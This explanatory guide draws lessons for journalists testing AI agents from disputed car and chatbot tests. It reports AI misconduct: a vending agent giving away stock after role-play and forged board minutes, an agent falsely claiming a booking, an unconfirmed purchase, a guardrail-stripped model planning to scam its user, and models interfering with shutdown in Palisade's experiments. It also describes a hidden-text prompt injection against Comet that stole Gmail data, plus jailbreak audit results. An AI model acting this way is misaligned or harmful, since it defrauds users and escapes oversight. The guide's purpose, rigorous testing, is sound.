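# How journalists and advocacy groups can test AI agents: standards drawn from disputed product tests

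## Who tests AI agents from outside, and what a test consists of

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card, so that it can carry out tasks with several steps as well as answer questions. The companies that make agents test them and publish some of the results. Journalists, consumer organisations and advocacy groups now test them too. These outside testers neither make nor regulate the products they test. Companies often reply that the tester contrived the situation, used the wrong version of the product or made too much of one bad attempt. Carmakers made similar complaints about media tests of their cars, sometimes correctly.

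### A vending machine in a newsroom

In mid-November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked the Wall Street Journal whether it would like an agent to run a vending machine in its newsroom. Joanna Stern accepted, and described what happened in a report that the Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted. Andon Labs, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* described in June 2025 as an AI safety evaluation company, built the hardware and software. The machine was a cabinet with a fridge bolted to it. It had no sensors, so Stern stocked it and logged its contents by hand. The agent, named Claudius, was told to make a profit. It ordered goods, set prices and dealt with staff over the chat app Slack. It started with $1,000, according to Wilkins's *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. People approved its orders at first, but later it could spend up to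 $80 per order without approval.

While only a handful of staff could use the agent, it followed its rules and refused to order a PlayStation 5. Then the Journal gave nearly 70 journalists access. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading it to act as a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a short giveaway. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut all prices to zero. Around the same time, it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, which the staff got for free. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The Journal returned the PlayStation.

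After a week, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the newer Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent as "chief executive" to supervise the first. This worked for a while, until Long produced a forged company document and fake board minutes that suspended the chief executive's powers. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again.

Stern thought the three weeks were a complete disaster, but Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that attacks the company's own products to find faults, thought they were a success. He saw every failure as something to fix and said earlier models would have done far worse. He also pointed out that this Claude had fewer guardrails than the one customers use. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company's account of the second phase, describes the newsroom as an adversarial setting that Anthropic did not control. The company had added no new defences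 against manipulation, and it suspected that many of the failures came from training the models to be helpful. It reported that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared at its own shops.

Nobody in this case disputes what happened, but Stern and Graham disagree about what it is evidence of. Settling that requires knowing exactly what the journalists were testing.

### What produces an agent's behaviour

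Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that an agent works in a loop. The agent plans a step, takes it, checks the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a decision from a person. The document lists four components that together produce the agent's behaviour: the model (the trained system), the harness (the instructions and guardrails the model operates under), the tools (the services the agent can use), and the environment (where the agent runs, including the files and websites it can reach there).

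The vocabulary is not settled. A United Nations University report, *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), uses "harness" for all the software and settings through which a model receives information, uses tools, keeps track of its work and affects things outside itself. Whichever term is used, a large part of what people call "Claude" or "ChatGPT" is this software and its settings rather than the model.

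Ordinary users seldom see the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to an agent, and small changes to it can affect how well the agent works. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to make Claude Code, its programming agent, less wordy by adding a line to the system prompt that capped most final answers at 100 words. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, one evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance for two models, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company withdrew the line after four days. Developers who used the models directly through the programming interface saw no change. Two other changes had also made the product worse that spring, and at first the company could hardly tell the complaints from the usual variation in user feedback.

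An agent's permissions matter as much as its instructions. A Claude user can let the agent read a calendar, make it ask before it sends an invitation, or block an action. So two people with the same app can have agents that do quite different things when they go wrong.

A test's configuration is everything that determines which product the tester used: the model version, the access route (the consumer app and the programming interface can differ), the account type, the settings, the tools and the permissions. Graham's remark about guardrails was a fair point about configuration, because readers shouldn't assume that the Claude on their own phone would behave as it did in the newsroom. The $80 limit is also part of the configuration. A PlayStation 5 costs several times that, so anyone who wants to know what the agent could do unaided has to ask who approved the order.

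### One test from start to finish

Consumer Reports' *Should You Use an AI Browser Like ChatGPT Atlas?* is a simpler case that any newsroom could copy. Nicholas De Leon, a reporter at the American consumer organisation, wanted to know whether browsers with built-in agents were worth having. He chose ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Copilot Mode in Microsoft Edge.

Next, De Leon wrote three scenarios. A scenario is the written situation, instructions and surroundings in which the tester places the agent. The agent had to book a table for two at a Mexican restaurant in Tucson on Saturday at seven, make a table comparing two laptops, and summarise the last five emails in an inbox. He opened a Gmail account just for the email test, so that no real correspondence was at risk. That account is also part of the scenario.

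De Leon then ran the tests. A run is one complete attempt at one scenario, started afresh. On the restaurant task, Atlas reached the final confirmation in about 90 seconds. Comet first searched the Caribbean, then corrected itself and took nearly three minutes to get to the same restaurant. Edge got stuck for more than two minutes and failed, but it succeeded when De Leon tried it again. If he had stopped after one run, he would have reported that Edge could not book a table. He might never have learned that it sometimes fails if the successful run had come first.

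In a case like this, an agent's closing message is poor evidence that it succeeded. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes what the agent reports from the outcome, because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. The tester has to check the database or ring the restaurant. Scoring rules can also be unfair to the agent. In one standard test, a Claude model found a loophole in an airline's policy that got the customer a better result, and the scoring rule counted this as a failure.

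Each run leaves a transcript, the full record of prompts, answers, tool calls and their results. De Leon's article gives the wording of the requests and the times, so readers can try the same requests themselves. It does not include transcripts, so they cannot check what the agents did during the runs. This hardly matters for an article whose verdict on switching browsers is "not yet", but it would matter a good deal if the article accused a company of wrongdoing.

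The last stage is publication, which includes the company's response. De Leon asked Perplexity about a security hole in Comet and printed its answer that users can stay safe by avoiding sites they do not trust. He also printed the objection that attackers can hide instructions in the comments on respectable sites.

### It can happen, it happens this often, this one is worse

A test can support three kinds of claim. Most disputes over outside tests start when someone publishes evidence for one kind and readers take it as evidence for another.

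A demonstration shows that a behaviour can occur. One run is enough if the tester can document the configuration, produce the transcript and state what they did to cause the behaviour. Researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, found the hole in Comet this way. They asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page where one comment contained commands in hidden text. Comet followed the commands, then went to a window where the user was logged in to Gmail and took information from it. But a run in which nothing goes wrong does not show that the agent is safe.

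The Journal's vending machine test was a good demonstration that an agent in that configuration would give away its stock to determined people with forged documents. It does not show how often this would happen, because the newsroom tried each of the two configurations only once. It also does not show whether the newer setup was better than the older one, because the model changed and a second agent was added at the same time, after the journalists had had a week's practice. The test provides little evidence of how the agent would handle customers who only want to buy a snack.

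To claim how often an agent does something, a tester needs a rate test. The tester runs stated scenarios repeatedly, starts each run afresh, fixes the scoring rule beforehand and counts every run, including uneventful successes. The result applies only to those scenarios. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, reports that AI shopping agents failed nearly half the time when the payments company Visa tested them on purchases such as televisions and laptops. How worrying that failure rate is depends on which purchases Visa picked and what it counted as failure.

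The number of agents that did something at least once can be mistaken for how often agents do it. Help Net Security's *Browser agents don't always respect your privacy choices* describes an academic study in which four of eight browser agents clicked "accept all" on a cookie banner in at least one scenario. This doesn't mean that "agents accept all cookies half the time", because the figure doesn't measure how often any of the four does it.

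A ranking, the claim that one product is worse than another, needs the most evidence. Testers have to put every product through the same scenarios, score them all the same way, and do enough runs that the gap between products is larger than the spread within each. Andon Labs, the firm that built the Journal's machine, also runs a simulated version called *Vending-Bench 2*, in which each model gets $500 and one simulated year to make money. Scores are averaged over five runs per model. In the September 2026 table, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, give or take $1,074, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, give or take $2,094, and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937, give or take $1,181. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is larger than their two margins combined, but the order of the two Claude models could easily reverse if Andon repeated the test.

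To rank models by their conduct, a tester also needs to define what counts as an offence. When Andon compared three newer models that month and looked for lies to suppliers, it had to allow for models often misremembering prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it at the time, or if its recorded reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Applying that rule requires full transcripts. The runs are also expensive, since one simulated year with Astra costs $810 in fees and five cost about $4,000. Most newsrooms will do better with a well-supported demonstration than with a ranking based on little evidence.

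### Why agents are harder to test than chatbots or cars

AI agents are harder to retest than cars. A car tester can buy the car, keep it and drive it again when the maker complains, but seven of the eight browser agents in the academic study ran their models on servers the tester doesn't control, where the company can change them overnight. The conditions of a test can also change. Nobody can repeat De Leon's restaurant request exactly, because that Saturday's tables can no longer be booked.

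The number of steps also matters. A chatbot gives an answer for the tester to mark, but an agent may take dozens of actions, each building on the last, so an early slip can spoil everything after it. If an agent gets each step right 98 times in 100, and the slips are independent, it will finish a 30-step task without a slip only about 55% of the time. It may complete the task more often than that, because agents sometimes catch their mistakes, as Comet did with the Caribbean. A tester who checks only the final result will miss both the slip and the recovery.

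The same input can also give different results. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two sets, with randomness set to zero where the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. Rewording a request without changing its meaning also altered the results, for some models much more than for others. Changing the format of the data around the agent did little harm to most of them, though the researchers tried only some of the changes an agent meets in real use. Across the models, which date from early 2024 to mid-2026, accuracy rose much faster than consistency.

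Finally, testing an agent can affect people who never agreed to take part. A chatbot's bad advice does nothing until someone follows it, but an agent that books a table takes it from another diner. Claudius's fish was real and still lives in the newsroom. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Operator, an OpenAI agent, once made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The researchers who studied the eight browser agents guarded against such harm by giving each agent a fictitious identity, which was wise because one agent tried to hand over a credit card number.

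### Who does the testing, and for whom

Newsrooms test AI products partly because companies' own tests leave out what journalists care about. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025), written by two researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center, urges journalists to design "fail tests" around their own work. The BBC had already done so and found that AI tools often distorted its articles. The investigative group Bellingcat found that GPT-5 was much worse than an older OpenAI model at working out where a photograph was taken. The Tow Center's own test, which covered when, where and by whom a photo was taken, found that GPT-5 had slightly improved. Both results can be right because the tests differed, but neither is enough to judge how well GPT-5 reads images in general.

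Outside testing can be useful even when companies test the right thing. The Tow Center researchers cite a study that found large companies privately tried many variants of their models on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, and released only the best scores. Anthropic concedes that each company uses its own methods to test how well its agents resist hidden commands, and that nobody independently verifies the results.

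Evaluators who work with a company, as Andon Labs did in the newsroom, get access that outsiders lack, but the company usually decides what that access covers. The Journal's test was only partly independent. Anthropic chose the model and the guardrails, but the journalists supplied the attacks and wrote what they liked.

Some firms test agents in order to sell something. Brave competes with Perplexity for users, and Visa earns its money from payments, including any that agents may eventually make. These interests don't make the findings false, and Perplexity's answer to De Leon did not deny what Brave had found. But they are a reason to ask such firms for the transcript and for the runs they left out. Newspapers should expect the same request, since a vending machine that sold crisps at a profit would have given them a much less interesting story.

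## When the tester makes the failure happen

An intervention is anything a tester adds to, removes from or changes in the ordinary use of a product. Testers have to intervene to find out how a product fails. Crash laboratories drive cars into walls and security researchers hide hostile text in web pages, and nobody calls this cheating. But some interventions can cause the failure on their own. Companies have good grounds to complain of rigging when an intervention may explain the result and the audience isn't told about it. The best-known case involves a pickup truck and toy rocket engines.

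### The truck in Indiana

On 17 November 1992 Dateline NBC, an American television news magazine, broadcast a 15-minute segment about General Motors pickups built between 1973 and 1987. The pickups had fuel tanks on their sides, outside the frame, and critics said a side collision could set the trucks on fire. Most of the segment dealt with more than 100 lawsuits against GM and the testimony of an expert who had once appeared for the company. It also included about 55 seconds of film in which a GM truck burst into flames when a car hit it.

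Two law firms later investigated that film for NBC. James Goodale, a media lawyer and former vice-chairman of the New York Times, went through their report in his column *The Inside Edition of 'GM v. NBC'* (Goodale, 1993). The producers spent $4,200. They hired the Institute for Safety Analysis, a consulting firm, which set up the crashes on a rural road in Indiana. The crew taped model rocket engines to two GM trucks to produce sparks, then pushed old cars down a hill into them. The first crash caused a small fire and the second none. NBC showed the first crash in footage that exaggerated the fire.

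The test involved other interventions besides the rocket engines. *The Libel Suit That Never Was* (Goodale, 1993) recounts that GM's investigators found the truck had an overfilled tank and an undersized cap. The cap came off on impact, and NBC's own consultants agreed that this let gasoline escape.

NBC told viewers that they were watching an unscientific demonstration but did not tell them about the igniters. The Holmes Report's *GM fights back against explosive media coverage* (1993) credits the network for calling the crash a demonstration rather than a "test".

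GM learned of them through the car magazine Popular Hot Rodding. *Crash Dummies* (Henderson, 1993) reports that a reader tipped off the magazine's editor, Pete Pesterre, who found the firefighters who had watched the crashes and then contacted GM's lawyers. GM obtained more video from the local fire department and found the wrecked trucks in a salvage yard. It also sued the consultants for their data on 20 January 1993. According to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Sues Company That Performed Crash Tests*, the consultants replied that their firm's head had been gathering news for NBC and that the First Amendment protected the material.

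Meanwhile, GM had sent NBC five letters. The first four went to a producer, and three of those never reached NBC's lawyers or managers. The lawyers found out about the rocket engines on 22 January, ten weeks after the broadcast, and Michael Gartner, the president of NBC News, found out on 31 January.

In the first week of February an Atlanta jury awarded $105.2 million to the parents of Shannon Moseley, a 17-year-old who died when his GM pickup caught fire after a collision. On 8 February GM sued NBC for defamation. Its general counsel, Harry Pearce, presented the evidence at a press conference lasting about two hours, which General Motors (1993) offered by satellite to any newsroom that wanted it. He accused NBC of "conscious deception", The Independent reported. NBC defended the programme that day but settled the next. Its anchors read an apology on air, and the two sides were still negotiating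 it less than five minutes before air time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NBC Admits It Rigged Crash, Settles GM Suit*. NBC also agreed to pay the $2 million cost of GM's investigation, and GM dropped the suit.

### Did the rockets start the fire?

NBC's staff had known about the igniters. The network said in its apology that they kept quiet because the consultants had told them the igniters did not start the fire. The consultants said a broken headlamp on the car that hit the truck had started it. The lawyers who investigated for NBC said the videotape appeared "to our untrained eyes" to support this. GM disagreed, and a later analysis for the company placed the start of the fire near the igniters.

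The two sides also disagreed about the leak. Pearce said that X-rays showed no hole in the tank. NBC's investigators said the video showed a small stream of gasoline coming from a small hole, and they had still photographs of a leak. Goodale was convinced that the rockets had nothing to do with the fire, and most people who know the story today would probably be surprised that anyone competent thought so. But everyone who examined the evidence had a stake in the outcome. The consultants had built the test, the law firms worked for NBC, and GM was fighting lawsuits over the same trucks.

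Both trucks carried rocket engines as igniters, so NBC had no crash without them to compare. A control run with another old truck would have settled much of the dispute. A control differs from the main run only in the factor that may have caused the result. Here, that meant using the same hill, the same kind of car and the same kind of truck, but no rocket engines. If that truck had also burned, GM would have had little reason to hold a press conference.

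The igniters caused the scandal, but they are easier to defend than the cap. Real collisions produce sparks by chance, so a tester who wants to know what happens when a spark meets leaking fuel can reasonably supply one, as long as the audience knows. NBC admitted that it wanted to be sure of a fire if gasoline leaked. The cap and the overfilled tank, however, affected whether gasoline leaked at all. NBC was blaming leaks on where GM had put the tank, and fuel that escapes through a badly fitting cap is not evidence for that.

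The trucks did raise a real safety question. When the segment aired, critics blamed their design for many deaths, and by February the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, was considering a recall of 4.7 million trucks. In October 1994 the Secretary of Transportation made an initial decision that the trucks had a safety defect. The government never made a final decision, and it withdrew the initial one as part of a settlement in which GM agreed to spend tens of millions of dollars on safety research and public education, according to NHTSA's *General Motors Pickup Truck Defect Investigation* (1995). In GM's favor, an appeals court overturned the Moseley verdict in 1994, and Henderson cites an analysis of fatal-crash records in which GM's pickups came out about 10% safer than the average passenger car.

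The 55 seconds of crash footage drew attention away from all of this. A week before GM's press conference, the press had been covering a teenager's death, but afterwards its subject was NBC. The Pew Research Center's *NBC's Believability Burned* (1993) records that the public found the network less believable. Gartner lost his job. Goodale thought NBC might well have won in court, because GM would have had to prove actual malice, meaning that NBC knew the report was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. He also thought the producers should have cut the crash, because the other 14 minutes made the case without it.

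### A short circuit in a Toyota

Seventeen years later, ABC News ran a better experiment but made a different mistake. Toyota was recalling millions of cars because their accelerator pedals could stick or catch on floor mats, and some drivers also blamed the electronics. On 22 February 2010, ABC showed its correspondent Brian Ross driving a Toyota Avalon that surged forward on its own. David Gilbert, a professor of automotive technology at Southern Illinois University, had altered the car's wiring. He testified to Congress the next day.

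In the Toyotas Gilbert tested, two sensors in the accelerator pedal each send a voltage to the engine computer, which checks one against the other. If the computer detects a fault, it stores an error code and cuts engine power. Gilbert connected the two signal wires through a resistor, so the computer could no longer use one signal to check the other. It stored no error code. He then connected the joined circuit to the sensor's five-volt supply. The computer read this as a floored pedal and opened the throttle fully. *Toyota Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (Gilbert, 2010) reports the same behavior in all four Toyotas he tried.

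At the hearing of the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2010), chairman Henry Waxman asked Gilbert whether he had definitely found the cause of the runaway cars, and Gilbert said no. His test cars had no history of the problem, and he had never examined a car that did. ABC made a stronger claim in its online headline, which described a design flaw "linked to runaway Toyotas".

Toyota's lawyers told the committee's staff that the company had reproduced Gilbert's result, but that he had "sabotaged" the cars. The engineering firm Exponent then examined his work for those lawyers. Exponent's *Evaluation of the Gilbert Demonstration* (2010) argued that for the same result to occur on the road, the insulation would have to fail on three separate wires. Two of them would then have to connect through roughly the right resistance, and after that the third would have to touch one of the first two.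 Exponent argued that such faults would leave visible marks, and it had found none on the parts it had inspected. Toyota's *Comprehensive Analysis Raises Concerns About Gilbert Congressional Testimony, ABC News Segment* (2010) compared the altered wiring to a remote-control accelerator.

Exponent also rewired a Mercedes, a BMW, a Honda, a Subaru and a Chrysler, and made all five surge. Gilbert had told Congress that other makes caught such faults almost instantly and that he had not managed anything close on a Buick. Testing other makes was the right control, because a fault that every make shares is no reason to single out Toyota. But the result does not settle the matter, because Exponent had to adjust the resistances from car to car, even for one Toyota, a 2007 Camry that detected the fault when the engineers followed Gilbert's exact procedure. A skilled engineer can probably make any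 car surge, so the useful comparison is how wide a range of faults each make fails to detect.

Sean Kane, whose firm, Safety Research & Strategies, had commissioned Gilbert's report, thought Exponent's work confirmed it. The firm's *Response to Toyota and Exponent Regarding Dr. David Gilbert’s preliminary report* fairly points out that Toyota had claimed its system would catch such errors, and Exponent had shown that it sometimes did not. The firm conceded that nobody had connected this failure to the drivers' complaints.

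### Two seconds of film and $150 an hour

The film was easier for most viewers to judge than the dispute about resistors. At the moment of the surge, ABC cut to a close-up of the rev counter shooting up. Gawker's *How ABC News' Brian Ross Staged His Toyota Death Ride* pointed out that the dashboard in this shot showed that the car was in park, with the parking brake on and a door open. ABC said it had filmed the same short circuit in a parked car because the picture from the moving car was too shaky. It replaced the shot online and called the choice a "misjudgment made in the editing room", according to 6abc's *2-second video causes headache for ABC News* (2010).

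ABC maintained that the two seconds made no difference to its findings. That is probably true of its findings about the wiring, since Exponent got the same result on an Avalon. But an engine revs faster in a parked car than in a moving one, so the footage from the parked car made the surge look more violent than it was. It also gave Toyota proof of a deception that anyone could understand without knowing electronics.

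Kane told Congress that he had paid Gilbert $1,800, sent him about $4,000 worth of equipment and would pay him $150 an hour for further work. Five law firms had sponsored Kane's research, and he believed all of them were suing Toyota. Gilbert testified that he had made the discovery on his own before Kane offered any help, partly using cars Toyota had donated for teaching. ABC did not mention these connections in the original broadcast. When Toyota demanded a retraction, ABC refused and said it had reported Gilbert's consulting work the day after the broadcast, according to Gawker's *Toyota Demands Retraction and Apology From ABC News Over Manufactured Death Ride*. Exponent was working for Toyota's lawyers, so neither side's engineers were disinterested.

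NHTSA asked NASA engineers to look for an electronic cause. In February 2011, after a ten-month study, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that the engineers had found no electronic flaw that could produce dangerous high-speed surges. The known causes were still the sticking pedals and the floor mats, for which Toyota had recalled nearly eight million vehicles. Toyota had also paid $48.8 million in penalties after investigations into how promptly it had acted. The danger in these cars was real, but Gilbert's short circuit was not a known cause of it.

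### Was the software even on?

In August 2022 the Dawn Project, a campaign group, released an advertisement in which a Tesla hit a child-size mannequin at about 20 miles an hour. The group's founder, Dan O'Dowd, said that cars using Tesla's Full Self-Driving software would "indiscriminately mow down children". O'Dowd paid for the test and also runs Green Hills Software, which makes operating systems for cars. Carscoops noted that the company could count as a competitor of Tesla.

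The news site Electrek said, based on footage from inside the car, that the software had "never engaged". According to Fortune (2022), the Dawn Project then produced a sworn statement that the driver had switched it on as the owner's manual instructs. The group later also pointed to raw data that cast doubt on parts of Electrek's report, according to the news story *Tesla demands removal of video of cars hitting child-size mannequins*. Electrek (2022) then asked why the advertisement had not used extra footage, released by the group, in which the software was visibly on.

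Tesla told the group to take the videos down. Jalopnik's *Tesla Wants Videos Of Its EVs Running Childlike Dummies Over Taken Down* reports that Tesla called the tests "likely fraudulent" in its letter. Tesla also complained of unsafe and improper use of the software, according to Gizmodo Australia. The Washington Examiner's *Tesla demands takedown of videos of cars mowing down child mannequins* reports that the company cited good results in tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. O'Dowd dismissed the letter.

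Some of Tesla's objections are much weaker than others. Good results in somebody else's test do not show that this car stopped for this mannequin. Using a mannequin on a closed course is an intervention, but a necessary one, since nobody can run the test with a child. Electrek's question about whether the software was driving is much more serious. If the software was off, the film does not show how it would respond to the mannequin.

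One continuous shot of the dashboard screen and the driver's feet would have answered it. A second drive with the software switched off would have given viewers a comparison. If the car stopped for the mannequin on any attempt, the advertisement should have included that footage too. Even with perfect footage, a few collisions would show that the software can fail to detect a child-size figure, but they would not support the word "indiscriminately".

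### An agent with a different model

The February 2026 WIRED article *I Loved My OpenClaw AI Agent—Until It Turned on Me* describes an agent that misbehaved after its user changed the model, although the title makes it sound as if the agent went bad by itself. Will Knight, who wrote the article, had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works with whichever model the user chooses, to his accounts. It ordered groceries, sorted his email and helped him bargain with his phone company. Knight then replaced the model with a version of an open OpenAI model that somebody had modified to remove its guardrails. The agent came up with a plan to scam Knight himself instead of bargaining with the company.

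Knight told his readers about the swap, so this was not rigging. His article also includes a rough control, since the same software had done similar jobs with an ordinary model without trying to defraud him. This suggests that the modified model was the cause. That is a useful warning for anyone considering installing one, but the title puts the blame on OpenClaw. People who saw only the title could easily conclude that an agent with its usual safeguards had tried to defraud its owner.

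Removing a model's guardrails is like fitting the wrong cap to a fuel tank, because both take away a safeguard against the failure. A tester may still have a good reason to do it, since criminals can download modified models too and the public may want to know how an agent behaves when it runs on one. But such a test provides very little evidence about the product most people use.

### Meta's "manufactured" conversations

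The Wall Street Journal tested Meta's chatbots without changing any software. Over several months, its reporters held hundreds of conversations with the bots, sometimes posing as teenagers. In April 2025 the paper reported that the bots would take part in sexual role-play with users who said they were minors. Meta responded that the described use was "so manufactured" that it was hypothetical, not even fringe, and complained of people who spend hours manipulating its products into extreme cases. It also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to users under 18 over a 30-day period.

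The reporters intervened by giving false ages and steering the conversations with what they typed. An adult who pretends to be 14 stands in for a real 14-year-old, much as a mannequin stands in for a child, because no responsible newspaper could have used a real child. Persistence is also fair to test, since teenagers are persistent. Meta's objection is strongest where reporters had to prompt a bot many times before it complied, and weakest where a bot raised the subject or made it more explicit without being asked.

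The Journal's test showed only that such conversations were possible, so the 0.02% figure doesn't refute it. The figure is also a share of all responses, including homework help, so it doesn't measure how many teenagers had such a conversation. Meta tightened its restrictions for minors after the Journal shared its findings, which suggests the company didn't consider the problem merely hypothetical.

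Still, the Journal could have made the charge harder to bring. For each kind of conversation, a reporter can repeat the same opening and then keep the later messages neutral, neither inviting the bot to go further nor telling it to stop. Comparing the two conversations shows how much the reporter's steering contributed. Another reporter can type the same words as in the original conversation but give an adult's age, to test whether the bot treats children differently from adults, which is what parents would most like to know.

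### What the chimpanzee's teachers did

AI researchers have had the same trouble with steering. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals its makers did not intend, with earlier attempts to teach language to apes. In the 1970s several teams believed that chimpanzees had learned to talk in sign language. One researcher, Herbert Terrace, later studied video of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and saw that it was largely responding to cues from its teachers.

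Summerfield and colleagues think some research on scheming repeats these mistakes. They object to striking anecdotes used in place of counts, prompts that push a model towards the behaviour the researchers are looking for, and experiments with no control. They also object to how quickly people describe a model's output in terms of human motives. These objections don't rule out scheming, but behaviour produced by a leading prompt is poor evidence of it, just as Terrace's videos showed that Nim's signing was poor evidence of language.

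A dispute from the same summer shows how much one sentence in the instructions can affect a test's result. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, gave models simple maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs even when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, and much more often when they didn't. Many people interpreted this as a machine trying to save itself.

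Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models interfered with the shutdown because they had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which came first. They kept the set-up and added a clear statement that the shutdown took priority. The interference disappeared in every model they tested. They concluded that the models had been confused about priorities while trying to finish the job, and that the experiment gave little support for a drive to survive.

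Palisade responded by varying the wording of the instructions and testing more models. Clearer instructions reduced the interference in many cases, but some models, including xAI's Grok 4, still interfered when explicitly told not to. The position of the instruction also affected the results. After the re-analysis, the original test no longer supported its most dramatic reading, but Palisade's new experiments supported the narrower claim that some models sometimes disobey a clear order to let themselves be shut down, which is worrying even if they have no survival instinct.

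### Taking the interventions out again

Every one of these disputes turned on a comparison that the tester could have made or shown before publication. The comparisons are mostly simple.

| Test | Intervention | What it might explain by itself | Comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC and GM | Rocket engines | The fire | The same crash without them |
| NBC and GM | Undersized cap, overfilled tank | The leak | The right cap and a normal fill |
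| Gilbert and Toyota | Resistor and extra wire | The surge | The same range of faults in other makes |
| Dawn Project and Tesla | Possibly a driver with the software off | The collision | Two filmed drives, software on and off |
| WIRED and OpenClaw | Model without guardrails | The plan to scam the user | The same task with the ordinary model |
| Journal and Meta | Steering by reporters | The sexual content | The same opening, then neutral messages |
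| Palisade | Two orders with no stated priority | The interference | The same task with the priority stated |

Testers should first record every intervention, including those that seem harmless. NBC's producers left the igniters out of their report because they believed the igniters had made no difference. A tester who believes this may be right, but should not decide it alone. For an AI agent, the record should include changes to the model or its settings, the tester's instructions, fake websites or documents, permissions the tester switched on, and anything typed during the run to keep the agent going. It should also include attempts the tester abandoned because nothing happened. Suzuki accused Consumer Reports of changing a driving test until a Suzuki tipped, and a tester who keeps rewriting a prompt until the agent misbehaves could face the same accusation.

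Next the tester removes the interventions one at a time. Suppose a newsroom finds that a shopping agent buys a television without asking. The reporter had switched off the approval step, told the agent to hurry, and built a fake shop with a countdown clock. The newsroom needs to test the original version, three versions that each lack one of these interventions, and a plain version with none of them. Ten runs of each makes 50 runs, or a few days' work for one person.

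If the purchases stop when the approval step is restored, the story is about that setting, and readers can protect themselves by leaving it on. If they stop only when the clock is removed, the story is about pressure from websites. If the agent misbehaves in all three reduced versions and behaves well only in the plain one, that usually means one intervention can cause the failure in place of another, so the newsroom should test each one alone before blaming any of them. If the agent buys the television in the plain version too, the newsroom has a much better story than it started with and can drop the fake shop.

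One clean run is not enough to establish or rule out a cause. An agent that misbehaves in three runs out of ten will behave properly in a single control run 70% of the time. If the change did not affect that rate, ten clean runs in a row would happen only about 3% of the time.

The newsroom should then publish both the version of the test in which the failure happens and the one in which it disappears, even though many reporters will feel that the second weakens the story. The company will run the second version anyway, as Toyota's engineers did within weeks, and if the newsroom left it out, the company will present the result as something the reporter hid.

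Some tests can't be run without an intervention such as a mannequin, a false age or a forged document. The tester should say what the intervention stands in for and how often ordinary users encounter the real thing. If nobody knows how often, the tester should claim in the headline only that the product can fail in this way.

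## Choosing which version of the product to test

A test without rigged equipment or leading prompts can still test the wrong product. Saying "we tested ChatGPT" doesn't identify the product, because OpenAI offers several models under that name, through both an app and a programming interface for developers (the API). *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a study from McGill University in Montreal, describes a free ChatGPT account that sometimes began a conversation on the flagship model, GPT-5.5, and continued it on the smaller GPT-5.3-mini. A reporter quoting such a conversation would be quoting two models, perhaps without noticing.

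### The McGill audit

In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced a bill, C-34, that would give chatbot companies safety duties. Steel and colleagues tested how well ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI already protected users from six of the harms the bill covers. An open-source model played a determined user. It opened each conversation harmlessly, then pushed for harmful content for up to 20 messages, in English or French, while another model scored the answers. An attempt succeeded only if an answer was both convincing and specific.

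Where a product had both an app and an API, the researchers attacked both with the same objectives and procedure, though the attacking model wrote new messages each time. Of 420 valid attempts, 60 for each combination of product and route, they report that 145 succeeded.

| Product | Successful attempts through the API | Successful attempts in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 37 of 60 (62%) | 23 of 60 (38%) |
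| Gemini | 37 of 60 (62%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Claude | 1 of 60 (2%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| Meta AI | no public API | 3 of 60 (5%) |

Steel and colleagues declined to conclude from the ChatGPT figures that safeguards in OpenAI's app stop many of the answers the API lets through, because the app and API figures come from different models. They tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, while the app gave their free account GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and GPT-5.5 the other 7%. The app's filters and hidden instructions could explain the gap, but so could the smaller model, which may refuse more often or write vaguer answers. The researchers also reached the API through a broker, OpenRouter, so their API results may differ from what OpenAI's direct customers get.

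They picked GPT-5.3-chat because its abilities are between those of the two models in the app. That was sensible, but a midpoint doesn't help much when the app runs the weaker model nearly all the time. They also needed to test GPT-5.3-mini through the API, if OpenAI offers it there. Comparing those results with the app's would isolate the effect of the app's safeguards, and comparing them with GPT-5.3-chat's would isolate the effect of the model.

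Steel and colleagues are less careful about Gemini when they conclude that Google's app adds essentially no protection. Attempts succeeded about as often in the app as through the API, but the app used a lighter model, 3.1 Flash Lite, 40% of the time. If that model is easier to persuade, the app's safeguards may be stopping some attempts, and the overall success rate could still be 67%. Only the Claude tests used the same model in both the app and the API, and the difference between one success and four is too small to interpret.

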